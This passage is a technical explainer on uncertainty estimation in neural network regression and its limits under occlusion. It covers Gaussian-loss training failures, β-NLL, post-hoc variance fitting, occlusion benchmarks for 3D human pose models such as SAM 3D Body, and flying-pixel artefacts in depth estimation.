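For a network whose prediction is not yet ideal, $D$ also includes the square of the network's mistake, $(m-\mu)^2$. Suppose a visible wrist has a true variance of 4 cm², but the network predicts a position 10 cm from the ideal one. The best variance for it to predict is then 104 cm², a σ of about 10 cm. A partly hidden wrist that the network predicts as well as possible could have the same σ. The loss does not distinguish these two cases, which causes most of the difficulties in training.

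### The forearm with an error bar

In the forearm example, the wrist is equally likely to be 20 cm nearer to the camera than the elbow or 20 cm farther away. The ideal Gaussian is then centred at a depth of 0 relative to the elbow, with a σ of 20 cm.

The σ is informative because it equals the actual error, 20 cm in either case. A program that receives this prediction could ignore the wrist or request a second photograph. But the predicted position is still the average of the two true positions, a depth where the wrist never is. The Gaussian peaks there, with a density 1.65 times as high as at either true position.

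The intervals are wrong in a similar way. For this image, a 60% interval reaches 16.8 cm to each side of the centre and never contains the wrist, while a 70% interval reaches 20.7 cm and always contains it. This happens even though the variance is exactly right, because the true distribution has nothing in the middle.

### Why hard cases can stay hard

Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues (2022) found in *On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks* that training may not reach the ideal solution, even on a very easy problem.

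Training changes the weights by following the gradient, the rate at which the loss changes with each output. For the predicted mean, the gradient is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \mu} = \frac{\mu - y}{\sigma^2}$$

Under squared error, the gradient with respect to the predicted mean $\mu$ is proportional to the error $\mu - y$, so larger errors lead to larger corrections. When the network also predicts its own uncertainty $\sigma$, this gradient is divided by the variance $\sigma^2$, so an error has less influence on training where the network predicts high uncertainty. A 10 cm error gives a gradient of 10/4 = 2.5 if the predicted $\sigma$ is 2 cm, but only 10/400 = 0.025, a hundredth as much, if $\sigma$ is 20 cm.

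If σ roughly matches the size of the error, as the loss encourages, the gradient is about 1 divided by the error. The better the network predicts a case, the stronger the correction it gets for that case. Seitzer and colleagues describe this as the rich getting richer. The effect is the same as training with squared error on a dataset in which difficult examples rarely appear.

The demonstration uses a sine curve, $y = 0.4\sin(2\pi x)$, with noise of standard deviation 0.01. A network trained with squared error reached the best possible fit in about 100,000 updates. The same kind of network trained with the Gaussian loss still missed part of the curve after 10 million. In repeats with other random seeds and optimisers, no run brought the root mean squared error below 0.1, ten times the standard deviation of the noise.

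The failure develops in stages. The network first fits a straight line and sets the variance to match the leftover errors. This fit is stable because the errors above and below the line cancel. Eventually one stretch of the curve starts to fit better, its predicted variance falls, and its share of the gradient rises. The rest of the curve keeps its large predicted variance, so its share falls. A flat line through a sine of this height has a mean squared error of about 0.08, while the noise has a variance of 0.0001, so a point in the well-fitted stretch gets about 800 times as much weight as one in the poorly fitted stretch. Seitzer and colleagues calculated that the effective probability of drawing a training point from the poorly fitted stretch fell from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 100,000.

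Some of this weighting is desirable. If a table hides the wrist, the network cannot learn to locate it, and large gradients from such images would only add noise to the weights. Kendall and Gal considered the weighting an advantage for this reason. But the network may also start out with large errors on a gymnast in a handstand, even with both wrists in plain view, because few people in the training set are upside down. The network can learn this pose, but if it assigns a large variance early in training, the gradients from these images may be scaled down so much that it learns little from them.

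### Weighting by a power of the variance

The remedy that Seitzer and colleagues propose, β-NLL, multiplies each example's loss by the predicted variance raised to a power β between 0 and 1:

$$L_\beta = \lfloor \sigma^{2\beta} \rfloor \left( \frac{(y-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2} + \frac{1}{2}\log\sigma^2 \right)$$

The brackets mark a stop-gradient operation, which tells the optimiser to treat the factor as a constant. The factor then acts as a separate learning rate for each input. Without the brackets, the network could lower its loss by shrinking the factor itself. The gradient on the mean becomes $(\mu-y)/\sigma^{2-2\beta}$. For the 10 cm error, this gives:

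| β | Gradient at σ = 2 cm | Gradient at σ = 20 cm | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary Gaussian loss) | 2.5 | 0.025 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.5 | 10 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 1 |

At β = 1, the mean's gradient is the same as under squared error. The gradient on the variance is still zero where σ² equals the expected squared error, so the best predictions are the same for every β. But β affects how closely a network of limited size, trained for a limited time, fits easy inputs relative to hard ones. The value of $L_\beta$ no longer measures how good the model is, so Seitzer and colleagues recommend monitoring training with the ordinary NLL.

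On the sine curve, networks trained with β = 0.5 or β = 1 fitted the whole curve. The ordinary loss failed for most combinations of network size and learning rate, though larger networks did somewhat better with it. On a second curve, whose noise grows with $x$, every β gave a good mean, and values above 0 gave nearly the same error bars as the ordinary loss.

In two further tests, the network had to predict how a simulated object would move after an action. In the simpler one, an object slides along a line. The root mean squared error was 0.0192 for the ordinary loss, 0.0064 for β = 0.5, 0.0074 for β = 1 and 0.0068 for plain squared error. The network trained with the ordinary loss predicted easy cases very accurately but assigned large variances to a tail of hard ones. The researchers found that these hard cases mattered most, because they captured physical interactions. In the second simulation,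 a robot arm picks up and places an object, and β = 0.5 reduced the error from 0.00163 to 0.00096.

The gains were much smaller for predicting depth from indoor photographs, the test closest to human mesh recovery. Compared with the ordinary loss, β = 0.5 reduced the error from 0.385 to 0.379 but worsened the log-likelihood from −4.52 to −7.50. Plain squared error had a slightly lower error of 0.378. In the other tests, methods based on Student's t-distribution, which has heavier tails than a Gaussian, usually had better likelihoods than β-NLL but less accurate means. Seitzer and colleagues suggest starting with β = 0.5 and say that no single loss suits every task, because the right choice depends on whether the uncertain cases are noisy or merely difficult.

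### Variances that collapse to zero

A different failure occurs when the network is large enough to memorise its training data. The label for a hidden wrist in a training photograph is one number, such as 20 cm nearer than the elbow, and the network can learn it even though nothing in the picture supports it. The training error is then close to zero, and so is the variance that minimises the loss.

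If the error is exactly zero, only the second term of the loss remains, and every halving of σ lowers the loss by 0.69, with no lower limit. The network therefore learns to predict a very small σ for its training images and tends to do the same for new ones. If it predicts a σ of 0.1 cm for a wrist in a new photograph but misplaces the wrist by 10 cm, the NLL for that wrist is about 4,998, compared with 2.8 for a σ of 10 cm.

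Wong-Toi, Boyd and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Pathologies of Deep Heteroskedastic Regression*, studied this collapse and its opposite, in which the network predicts the same mean for every input and attributes all differences between labels to noise. They penalized large weights separately in the networks that predict the mean and the variance, and trained many models with different penalty strengths.

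When both penalties were weak, the mean passed through nearly every training point and the variance vanished. When most of the penalty fell on the mean, the mean was flat and the variance matched each individual error. Useful models lay in a region between these extremes. Its boundary was often sharp, so a small change in a penalty could move a model from one failure to the other. Calculations that replaced the networks with arbitrary smooth functions produced a similar map. Wong-Toi and colleagues prove that, in this idealised setting, the loss has no minimum without a penalty. They advise searching along only one diagonal of the map, which reduces the number of models to train from about $N^2$ to $N$.

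Large networks come close to the idealised setting. *Deep Heteroskedastic Regression* (Jordahn, Harrison and colleagues, 2026) trained networks to estimate people's ages from photographs of their faces. With the ordinary Gaussian loss, the NLL on new faces was 27.4. Multiplying every predicted variance by a single factor, fitted on photographs not used for training, reduced the NLL to 3.37. The predicted variances had been far too small, but a constant factor was enough to correct most of the problem.

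β-NLL does not prevent this collapse, because it changes the weight of each example and not the variance that fits best. On the same photographs, its NLL was 12.1 before rescaling and 3.32 after. Rescaling made little difference on two datasets of tables of numbers, one on house prices and one on the release years of songs. Jordahn and colleagues suggest that training there stopped before the networks had begun to memorise.

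### Keeping the variance from disturbing the mean

The mean and variance usually come from one network with shared early layers. Training the variance therefore changes the features that the mean relies on, so adding a variance output may make the predicted positions less accurate. *Faithful Heteroscedastic Regression with Neural Networks* (Stirn, Wessels and colleagues, 2022) calls a method faithful if its mean is at least as accurate as that of the same network trained without a variance output.

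Two changes to the gradients achieve this. The first multiplies the mean's gradient by the predicted variance, which cancels the division by that variance and leaves the gradient of squared error. The second stops the variance's gradient from reaching the shared layers, so that only the variance head, the last few layers, learns from it. With both changes, the shared layers and the mean head get the same updates as in a network without a variance head. If both networks start from the same weights and see the same data in the same order, they end up predicting exactly the same mean. β-NLL at β = 1 makes the first change but not the second.

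Stirn and colleagues illustrate the difference with a noisy curve of about 500 points, including one isolated point on each side of the rest. With the ordinary loss, the network fitted the crowded middle but missed the isolated point on the right by a wide margin, raised the variance there and never corrected the error. The second change alone gave the same result, and β = 0.5 reduced the problem without removing it. The first change alone, both changes together and β = 1 all fitted both isolated points. An unusual but visible pose is comparable to the isolated point on the right.

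On 11 standard datasets, the faithful network's mean was as accurate as the theorem requires. Training with the ordinary loss sometimes gave a much less accurate mean. For the drag on yacht hulls, it gave a root mean squared error of 0.657, compared with 0.023 for the network without a variance output. Always predicting the average would give about 1.

These results also cast doubt on a comparison by Wong-Toi and colleagues. On a dataset about the strength of concrete, they report a mean squared error of 14.99 for β-NLL, with a standard deviation of 28.75 over six runs, and 0.11 for their own method. Always predicting the average would give about 1, so some of the β-NLL runs must have failed completely. In the tests by Stirn and colleagues, β-NLL at 0.5 had a root mean squared error of 0.269 on the same data, or a mean squared error of about 0.07. The networks and data splits differed, but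 the results suggest that β-NLL can be unstable, not that its error is usually a hundred times that of Wong-Toi and colleagues' method.

A faithful network can never be more accurate than its counterpart without a variance output, as Stirn and colleagues acknowledge, whereas β-NLL was more accurate than that counterpart in a few of their tests. The evidence on the quality of a faithful network's error bars is mixed. Stirn and colleagues report that their method had the best calibration, or tied for it, on 8 of the 11 datasets, but they left out any competitor whose mean was significantly less accurate. On Boston house prices, for example, they excluded the ordinary loss even though it had the better calibration score (0.010 compared with 0.030). Jordahn and colleagues later compared nine methods by interval score, which rewards narrow intervals and penalises those that miss the true value,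 and found that the faithful method had the worst average rank.

Jordahn and colleagues' explanation is that training a network only to predict the mean does not reward keeping information that matters only for the variance. For example, the wrist might be visible at table height in one photograph and hidden in another, where its average position is also at table height. The correct mean is the same for both, so the last layers can discard the difference between the photographs, and a variance head that receives only those layers' output could not recover it.

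### Fitting the variance afterwards

Jordahn and colleagues propose training the network to predict the mean first, with squared error and no variance output, then freezing it and fitting the variance on held-out data. Because the network has not trained on this data, its errors there are about as large as those a user would encounter, and memorised labels can't drive the variance to zero. They trace this idea to a 1994 proposal by David Nix and Andreas Weigend for much smaller networks.

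To recover information that the last layer may have lost, the method reads the internal values of several layers. For each layer $l$, it multiplies the layer's values $z^l$ by a set of learned weights, adds up the products and passes the sum through a function that keeps the result positive:

$$\sigma_l^2(x) = \mathrm{softplus}\big(W_l^\top z^l(x)\big)$$

Minimizing the Gaussian loss with the mean held fixed gives the weights $W_l$. The final prediction is an equally weighted mixture of the Gaussians from all the layers. These Gaussians share the same mean, so the predicted position is the same as the original network's.

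The tests covered 13 quantities: ten chemical properties of molecules, age from face photographs, and the two tabular datasets. For a fair comparison, the researchers let every competing method use the held-out data to rescale its variances. The new method had the lowest NLL on 10 of the 13 quantities, and β-NLL had the lowest on the other three. On the face photographs, the new method had an NLL of 3.25 and an average age error of 4.88 years, compared with 3.32 and 4.87 years for β-NLL. The new method trailed β-NLL by the most on a molecular property for which the network trained with squared error also predicted the mean much less accurately, with an error of 0.077 compared with 0.043. The new method freezes that network's mean, so it could not reduce this error.

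Individual middle layers usually gave better variance estimates than the last layer, which fits the explanation about lost information. The method needed so little held-out data that, for one molecular energy, 200 examples were enough for it to beat the jointly trained networks, which had learned from 110,000. The researchers also added variance estimates to two large chemistry models that would have been too expensive to retrain.

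The same approach could in principle add error bars to a released body model such as SAM 3D Body, but the paper has no tests on body pose. The held-out photographs would need measured positions for hidden joints. If the labels came from fitting a body model to the visible parts, the predicted variance would measure error relative to that fit, not to the joint's true position.

Jordahn and colleagues mostly did not observe the optimisation failure that Seitzer and colleagues describe. On the face photographs, the ordinary Gaussian loss gave an average error of 4.86 years, slightly below the 4.88 of plain squared error. It was worse on some molecular energies, with an error of 6.00 compared with 5.59 in the worst case. The variances were on the wrong scale, but they often ranked the inputs correctly. The researchers suspect that earlier studies stopped training when the NLL on held-out data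 was lowest, which can happen long before the mean is fully trained if the network is becoming overconfident.

That may explain some of the earlier results, but not the sine curve, where training continued for 10 million updates. The loss itself therefore causes the neglect of hard cases, though a large network trained until its mean stops improving may be little affected. Seitzer and colleagues' observation that larger networks were less affected is consistent with this. Neither study tested occluded bodies, and an average error could hide the neglect of a few rare poses.

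### What one variance per coordinate leaves out

A variance for each coordinate describes the coordinates one at a time. If a cupboard door hides an arm, the elbow and wrist are likely to be too near or too far together, because a bone connects them. The Gaussian loss can represent this with a covariance matrix Σ, which Stirn and colleagues use in their general formula:

$$L = \frac{1}{2}\log|\Sigma| + \frac{1}{2}(y-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(y-\mu)$$

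The diagonal of Σ contains the variances, and the other entries are the covariances between errors. Suppose the depths of the elbow and wrist each have a σ of 10 cm and their errors have a correlation of 0.9. If both joints are 10 cm nearer than predicted, the second term is 0.53. If one is 10 cm nearer and the other 10 cm farther, it is 10. With separate variances, the term is 1 in both cases, so shifting both joints together is as probable as shifting them in opposite directions. Poses sampled using separate variances will therefore include many in which the elbow and wrist are shifted in opposite directions.

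For a skeleton with 17 joints, and so 51 coordinates, a network must predict 1,326 distinct entries to fill a full covariance matrix Σ, compared with 51 if it predicts only variances. A parametric body model supplies some of the correlations without the network having to predict them, because an error in the shoulder angle moves the elbow and wrist together. Even a full covariance matrix cannot keep bones rigid when it describes joint positions, because it spreads the wrist over an ellipsoid, while the possible positions lie on a sphere around the elbow.

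A covariance matrix also doesn't help when there are several distinct answers, because a Gaussian has one peak whatever its shape. If the forearm is equally likely to be in either of two poses, the predicted Gaussian has a centre of 0 and a σ of 20 cm. A fully hidden hand that is equally likely to be anywhere within 35 cm of its average depth would get nearly the same σ. So the output doesn't distinguish two possible poses from a continuous range. The mixture that Jordahn and colleagues use has the same limitation because all its parts share one mean. Separate peaks require separate means, as in Bishop's mixture density networks.

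A variance also does not state whether a part is visible. A large σ may mean that the wrist is hidden, blurred or in an unfamiliar pose. Visibility can instead be a separate output. Kumar, Marks and colleagues (2020), in *LUVLi Face Alignment*, trained a network to find 68 landmarks, such as the corners of the eyes and mouth, in a photograph. For each landmark, it predicts a location μ, a 2 × 2 covariance matrix Σ and a probability $\hat v$ that the landmark is visible. With $v = 1$ for a visible landmark and $v = 0$ for an invisible one, the loss is

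$$L = -(1-v)\log(1-\hat v) - v\log \hat v - v\log P(p \mid \mu, \Sigma)$$

where $p$ is the labelled location and $P$ is a Gaussian or a heavier-tailed Laplacian density. The first two terms penalise a wrong visibility estimate. If $\hat v$ is 0.9, they add 0.11 when the landmark is visible and 2.3 when it is not. The last term is the location loss, and the factor $v$ switches it off for invisible landmarks.

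The definition of "visible" depends on what people can label. Kumar and colleagues relabelled over 19,000 faces and found that annotators were very bad at locating landmarks on the far side of a turned head. These landmarks have no labelled location and count as invisible. Landmarks behind a hand, hair or goggles do have one, so the network has to represent uncertainty about them through the covariance matrix Σ. This matrix covers only the horizontal and vertical errors of a single landmark, so the model treats the errors of two neighbouring landmarks behind the same hand as independent.

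Switching off the location loss for hidden landmarks is reasonable when training a face detector, which can leave them out. But human mesh recovery has to output a complete body, so a network trained this way would still have to place a hidden wrist without having learned where hidden wrists tend to be.

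## Tests that hide part of the scene

Researchers can score a network's prediction for a hidden wrist only if they know where the wrist was, and ordinary photographs rarely come with that information. Computer-generated scenes do, because the program that draws a table also stores the position of the hand underneath it.

### Nine lifting networks on BlendMimic3D

In *Benchmarking 3D Human Pose Estimation Models Under Occlusions*, Lino, Santiago and Marques (2025) used such scenes to compare nine networks that estimate 3D joint positions from 2D ones. Their dataset, BlendMimic3D, contains animated people among objects, filmed by four virtual cameras, with every joint in every frame labelled as visible to the camera or hidden. On average, a third of the joints in a frame are hidden. The networks had been trained on Human3.6M, where little blocks the view, and the researchers did not retrain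 them.

A lifting network doesn't receive the image, so covering pixels would not affect it directly. Lino and colleagues instead took the true 2D position of each hidden joint and added Gaussian noise to imitate a 2D detector's guess. Visible joints kept their exact positions. The images are about 1,000 pixels wide, and the noise had a standard deviation between 1 and 50 pixels along each axis. The table gives the MPJPE in millimetres over all joints except the central hip, which the researchers left out because some of the networks automatically set its error to zero.

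| Network | Type | True 2D positions | 10-pixel noise | 30-pixel noise | 50-pixel noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VideoPose3D (2019) | Convolutional | 73.9 | 74.8 | 91.1 | 123.1 |
| P-STMO (2022) | Transformer | 75.4 | 75.0 | 114.6 | 160.4 |
| MixSTE (2022) | Transformer | 69.5 | 79.3 | 131.9 | 175.2 |
| PoseFormerV2 (2023) | Transformer | 73.2 | 73.8 | 84.6 | 111.9 |
| D3DP (2023) | Diffusion | 69.8 | 77.5 | 127.8 | 169.3 |
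| DiffuPose (2023) | Diffusion | 83.5 | 101.2 | 168.7 | 223.3 |
| FinePose (2024) | Diffusion | 69.8 | 77.3 | 133.1 | 183.9 |
| DTF (2024), given the occlusion labels | Transformer | 80.8 | 93.4 | 94.1 | 95.7 |

The ninth network, T3D-CNN, expects hidden joints to be missing, not noisy, so the researchers tested it separately.

The most accurate networks on clean input were among the worst on noisy input. MixSTE had the lowest error with true positions, but 30-pixel noise nearly doubled that error. PoseFormerV2's error was 4 mm higher with true positions, but the noise added only 11 mm. PoseFormerV2 represents a clip of motion by its slow and fast components, and Lino and colleagues suggest this suppresses the jitter of badly located joints.

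### Why the diffusion models did worse

In this test, all three diffusion models had larger errors at 30 pixels than VideoPose3D, a much simpler network from 2019. A diffusion model starts from random numbers and turns them into a pose by removing noise in many small steps. Different starting numbers can lead to different poses, which might help with ambiguity. Lino and colleagues say the errors are larger because the 2D pose guides every step, so a misplaced joint affects all of them.

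D3DP's sensitivity seems to come from MixSTE rather than from diffusion. D3DP uses a version of MixSTE to remove the noise, while MixSTE on its own makes a single prediction without diffusion. D3DP got worse by 58 mm and MixSTE by 62 mm. If diffusion were the problem, D3DP should have lost more than MixSTE.

The scoring also removed the main advantage of a model that can produce several poses. Lino and colleagues averaged each diffusion model's poses into one before measuring the error, because picking the best pose requires knowing the true one, and another common way of choosing relies on the 2D positions they had corrupted. But an average of several poses can be an impossible pose, as the propositions about rigid bones show. The result therefore applies to diffusion models used as point-estimate regressors, and does not show whether any of the separate poses was close to the truth.

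### How much of the error comes from the 2D detector

All of the increase from left to right in the table comes from wrong 2D positions, because the test changes nothing else. Occlusion does not affect a lifting network that is given the true 2D positions, yet the errors with true positions were 69 to 84 mm. MixSTE has an error of 40.9 mm on Human3.6M even with a real detector's output, so much of its error on BlendMimic3D comes from the change of dataset. The two datasets define some joints differently, and BlendMimic3D includes people less than 2.5 metres from the camera, where all the networks did worse.

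How realistic the noise is determines how much error to blame on a detector. Lino and colleagues ran two detectors, CPN and Detectron2, on the BlendMimic3D images:

| Joint | CPN, average error (pixels) | Detectron2, average error (pixels) |
|---|---|---|
| Visible | 6.1 | 6.8 |
| Hidden by the person's own body | 11.5 | 14.3 |
| Hidden by an object or outside the frame | 19.8 | 28.1 |

The researchers represented occlusion with noise that has a standard deviation of 30 pixels along each axis. This noise moves a joint by 37.6 pixels on average, which is more than either detector's average error in the hardest case. To match those averages, the noise would need a standard deviation of about 16 pixels for CPN and 22 for Detectron2. The loss caused by a real detector should therefore fall between the 10-pixel and 30-pixel columns, which is between 10 and 62 mm for MixSTE and between 1 and 11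 mm for PoseFormerV2. These ranges are rough because the researchers did not feed the detectors' actual output for these images into the lifting networks.

Artificial noise also changes at random from frame to frame and averages to zero, so a network that takes 243 frames as input can cancel much of it. But a detector that mistakes a table edge for a wrist is likely to repeat the mistake in the next frame, so PoseFormerV2's advantage might be smaller with a real detector.

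A more basic limit of this test is that each network received a 2D wrist position scattered around the true one, a clue that a photograph of a covered hand may not contain. The benchmark therefore measures how well lifting networks tolerate inaccurate input, and leaves untested how they fill in a limb when they have no information about it.

### Telling the network which joints are hidden

DTF was the only network in the table that received the occlusion labels, and its error hardly changed as the noise grew. At 50 pixels it had the lowest error of all. However, the first pixel of noise raised its error from 80.8 to 93.4 mm, which suggests that DTF loses some useful information whenever it treats a joint as hidden. The labels also came from the program that generated the scenes. In practice, another model would have to predict which joints are hidden, and it would make mistakes.

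DTF's original design did much worse, with an error of 302 mm at every noise level. It deletes the hidden joints' positions and fills each gap from the nearest frame in which the joint is visible, searching up to 40 frames in each direction. Many joints in BlendMimic3D stay hidden for longer than that, so their gaps remain empty.

T3D-CNN had a similar problem with occlusion patterns that differed from its training. Hiding joints during training helped only when the test hid about as many. A version trained with 16 of the 17 joints missing had an error of 74 mm when the test also removed 16, but more than 1,000 mm when every joint was present. A version trained with eight joints missing had an error of 57 mm when the test removed eight and 257 mm when it removed twelve. On BlendMimic3D's natural occlusions, the best version still had an error of 315 mm.

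### Why wrists and feet suffer most

In a second experiment, Lino and colleagues added 30-pixel noise to one joint at a time for 100 frames and left the others exact. The wrists, feet, nose and head had the largest errors, while the hips and shoulders had smaller ones. Because every joint received the same noise, neither a joint's size nor how often it is hidden can explain the difference, although the researchers point out that hands and feet are small, move fast and are often hidden.

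A better explanation is how tightly the rest of the body constrains each joint. A shoulder lies between the neck and the upper arm and cannot move far relative to the chest. A wrist is attached only to the forearm, so if its 2D position is wrong, the elbow limits it only to a sphere centred on the elbow, and the other joints add little. Speed may also matter, because a network can fill in a slow joint from neighbouring frames more easily than a fast one.

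Wrists and feet had larger errors than other joints even when everything was visible, so occlusion adds to an existing difficulty. The label "hidden" does not by itself mean that a joint is hard to locate. The hips were labelled hidden most often, because the three hip joints lie on one line and the animation software could not easily separate the part of the body that belongs to each, but the networks still located them well.

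### SAM 3D Body under truncation and close contact

SAM 3D Body is a strong argument for returning a single answer. It works directly from the image, so covering an arm removes evidence. Yang and colleagues tested it on scenes where they knew the full 3D body, because the scenes were either computer-generated or recorded by more than 100 cameras. They used rules to sort the images into categories, such as people standing close together or people partly outside the frame. The table gives the MPJPE in millimetres for SAM 3D Body and two models from 2025 in some of these categories.

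| Category | CameraHMR | PromptHMR | SAM 3D Body | Reduction from the better earlier model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average viewpoint | 62.7 | 62.8 | 35.2 | 44% |
| Close interaction | 91.0 | 98.1 | 45.0 | 51% |
| Ambiguous depth | 102.3 | 91.8 | 52.7 | 43% |
| Upper body cut off | 79.7 | 80.9 | 48.8 | 39% |
| Lower body cut off | 97.8 | 118.7 | 67.1 | 31% |
| Severe truncation | 213.6 | 168.2 | 113.7 | 32% |

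SAM 3D Body was the most accurate in every category, often by a wide margin. A model can therefore improve a great deal on difficult images while still predicting a single answer instead of a distribution.

The improvement was smallest where part of the body lay outside the picture. That fits the distinction between difficult images and missing information. When two wrestlers overlap, many of their limbs are still partly visible and a better model can trace them, but no model can trace legs that are below the edge of the photograph. The categories may also differ in how unusual the poses are, so the pattern is only suggestive.

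The averages probably understate the error for the hidden parts. If half the joints of a severely truncated person are in view and have the usual error of about 35 mm, the hidden joints would have to be off by about 192 mm on average to produce an overall error of 114 mm.

Yang and colleagues also scored the model on photographs by the percentage of joints that fall close enough to their labelled 2D positions. With the lower body cut off, the model scored 62.0 on body joints, compared with 46.5 for PromptHMR. Yang and colleagues attribute the gap to a much stronger prior over plausible poses. With the upper body cut off, the model scored 64.5, only slightly above CameraHMR's 62.4. A 2D score also doesn't measure whether a limb is too near the camera or too far away.

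People also preferred SAM 3D Body's results. Participants saw the output of two models and chose which better matched the photograph. SAM 3D Body won on 83.8% of the test items against NLF, the strongest earlier model in that comparison. This is good evidence about visible limbs, but participants had no more information than the model about a hidden arm, so they could judge only whether its position looked believable.

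### What the training data contributes

SAM 3D Body was trained on about 7 million images. To find useful ones, Yang and colleagues looked at the pictures on which the current version made its largest errors and described each problem in a few words, such as an unusual pose or a person behind an object. A vision-language model, which can match pictures to descriptions, then searched tens of millions of images for similar cases, and annotators labelled them. The researchers repeated this process as SAM 3D Body improved. During training, they sometimes gave it a joint position or an outline of the person as a hint, so that users can do the same when an image is ambiguous.

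One experiment separates the effect of familiar data from everything else. The researchers trained the model once without the dataset under test and once with training images from it. The errors are again MPJPE in millimetres:

| Test data | Best earlier model | SAM 3D Body, dataset left out | SAM 3D Body, dataset included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmony4D (close-contact sports) | 70.8 | 54.0 | 33.9 |
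| Goliath (studio with over 500 cameras) | 54.5 | 46.5 | 28.8 |
| Synthetic people | 80.7 | 75.5 | 47.2 |

On Harmony4D, where people often block each other from view, 20 mm of the 37 mm improvement came from adding training images from the same dataset. On the synthetic images, the model was only 5 mm better than PromptHMR until it had trained on similar images. It is unclear how much of the remaining improvement comes from the network's design, because the earlier models were trained on different data.

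SAM 3D Body's lead in the category test would probably be smaller on unfamiliar images. The test uses synthetic images and recordings from studios with more than 100 cameras, the same kinds of material as the training data, and it was probably run on the fully trained model. The model's error of 35.2 mm for average viewpoints lies between its errors on Goliath and on the synthetic images after training on both, and is well below its errors when either was left out of training. On EMDB, which Yang and colleagues kept out of training, the better version of SAM 3D Body had an error of 61.7 mm, compared with 68.4 mm for NLF.

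The images in a fair test of occlusion should also be chosen without regard to how well any competing model does on them. Yang and colleagues selected their hardest photographs with the same search process that supplied some of the training images. *Fast and Accurate Body Estimation in Pixels, World Space and Scenes* (2026) chooses the images for its test set, FAB-Hard, more carefully, by properties such as lighting and occlusion and never by any method's error. One part of FAB-Hard is devoted to occlusion.

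### Unusual bodies made typical

*Investigating Anthropometric Fidelity in SAM 3D Body* (Aiersilan, Cheng and Hahn, 2026) tested the model on photographs of people who were pregnant, were severely obese, had a curved spine or had lost a limb. The surfaces it returned looked more like typical bodies, just as it replaces a hidden limb with a more usual one. In the published examples, the pregnant woman's abdomen is too flat and the curved spine is too straight. These features were visible in the photographs, so occlusion cannot be the reason.

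The evidence is mostly visual. The paper shows one example of each condition and compares the model's output with a body scanner's for two women, one of them pregnant. It also describes a test on 500 pairs of images and clinical scans, but calls this set "hypothetical yet clinically grounded" and gives no error figures for it. The test was to measure the distance between surfaces in two ways. Chamfer distance goes from each point to the nearest point on the other surface, while earth mover's distance pairs each point with a different point on the other surface and so penalises missing volume more. The paper states that earth mover's distance rises for unusual bodies, but this is weak evidence without numbers or a clear account of the data.

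Yang and colleagues' own results give some independent support. The average error over surface points was 36.6 mm for people with an average body mass index, 48.5 mm for those with a very high one and 51.8 mm for those with a very low one. Both earlier models also did worse at the extremes. These figures confirm that unusual bodies are harder to estimate, but they don't show whether the estimates are biased towards the typical body.

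Aiersilan and colleagues propose three causes. The body model describes the shape of the torso and limbs with only 20 numbers. The image encoder, DINOv3, learned to treat different pictures of the same kind of thing as similar, so it may discard details of body shape. And annotators who start from the model's smooth prediction may remove real irregularities.

All three are plausible, but the paper tests none of them. Fitting the body model directly to the scans could test the first. If the best fit still had a flat abdomen, the cause would be the 20 numbers. Otherwise, it would be the network's predictions. The paper's claim that too few numbers must push every body towards the average does not follow, because the closest available shape to a pregnant woman need not be the average shape. Comparing the two versions of SAM 3D Body that Yang and colleagues trained could test the second, since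 only one uses DINOv3.

The training loss is a fourth possible cause, also untested. Yang and colleagues use squared error for the shape parameters, which would favour an average shape wherever loose clothes or a lack of similar people in the training data made the prediction uncertain.

### Depth at the edge of an occluder

Averaging is easier to see in depth estimation, because the network predicts only one number per pixel. Suppose a chair is 2 metres from the camera and the wall behind it is 5 metres away. A pixel on the chair's outline contains some of both, and the network may not be able to tell which surface it belongs to. If both are equally likely, predicting 3.5 metres minimises the expected squared error, but that depth is in the empty space between the chair and the wall.

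Predicting the logarithm or the inverse of depth moves the point but doesn't put it on a surface. Averaging the logarithms of the two depths gives 3.16 metres, and averaging their inverses gives 2.86 metres. When a program turns the depth map into a 3D model, these errors appear as a trail of points between the chair and the wall, which researchers call flying points or flying pixels.

Bian, Xu and Gao (2026), in *Modeling Depth Ambiguity*, trace flying points to the practice of giving each pixel a single depth. Their alternative follows Bishop's idea of predicting a mixture. For each pixel, the network outputs $K$ possible depths $\hat D_k$, each with a width $b_k$ and a probability $\pi_k$:

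$$p(D) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{\pi_k}{2b_k} \exp\left(-\frac{|D-\hat D_k|}{b_k}\right)$$

Training minimises the NLL of the true depth under this distribution. To produce an ordinary depth map, the method picks whichever of the $K$ depths has the highest density. If the odds are 60:40 for the chair and both surfaces have a width of 10 cm, the density is 3 at the chair and 2 at the wall, so the method outputs the chair's depth of 2 metres.

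The method can still pick the wrong surface. In this example, it would be 3 metres off in 40% of cases, with an expected squared error of 3.6 m², compared with 2.16 m² for the average. It also doesn't always pick the more probable surface. If the width were 20 cm for the chair and 10 cm for the wall, the densities would be 1.5 and 2, and the method would output the wall despite its lower probability. But both answers are real surfaces, and for a robot that has to avoid the chair, that matters more than a small average error.

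Bian and colleagues added their method to existing depth networks, including Depth Anything 3 and VGGT, by changing little more than the last layer and the loss. They report that the method removed most flying points, even in blurred images. To test whether the extra outputs alone explained this, they compared it with MoE3D, which also predicts several depths per pixel but averages them and trains on the average. The extra outputs accounted for only a small part of the improvement. This comparison is better evidence that averaging causes the problem than the tests on bodies provide, because the networks were otherwise nearly the same.

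The explanation is slightly more complicated for the many depth networks that minimise absolute error. At odds of 60:40, their best answer would be exactly the chair's depth, so an ideal network would produce flying points only at even odds. Real networks produce them more often, perhaps because their predictions change gradually from one pixel to the next and pass through the depths in between.

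### Why the average depth error hides flying points

Jiang (2026), in *Which Depth Estimator for Jetson AGX Orin?*, compared how often nine families of depth estimators produce flying points on ten indoor scenes with accurately measured depth. Six families use one camera, and three use stereo, meaning two cameras side by side. At depth edges, the single-camera models placed 17 to 46% of points between the foreground and the background. Learned stereo methods misplaced 2 to 9% of points this way, and an older stereo method that matches small patches misplaced 1%.

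These errors hardly change the standard score, which is the average error as a percentage of the true depth. If 2% of an image's pixels lie on edges, and 30% of those are off by half their true depth, the errors add 0.3 percentage points to the score. The best single-camera models had an average error of about 12%, so removing every flying point might barely raise a network's ranking.

The comparison also shows the value of a second view. The patch-matching method has another advantage at edges, because it checks that the left and right images agree and gives no depth where they don't. At half resolution, it returned a depth for 85% of the pixels. Jiang works for NODAR, a stereo-camera company, so he has an interest in the outcome, but the code and the results for each scene are public.

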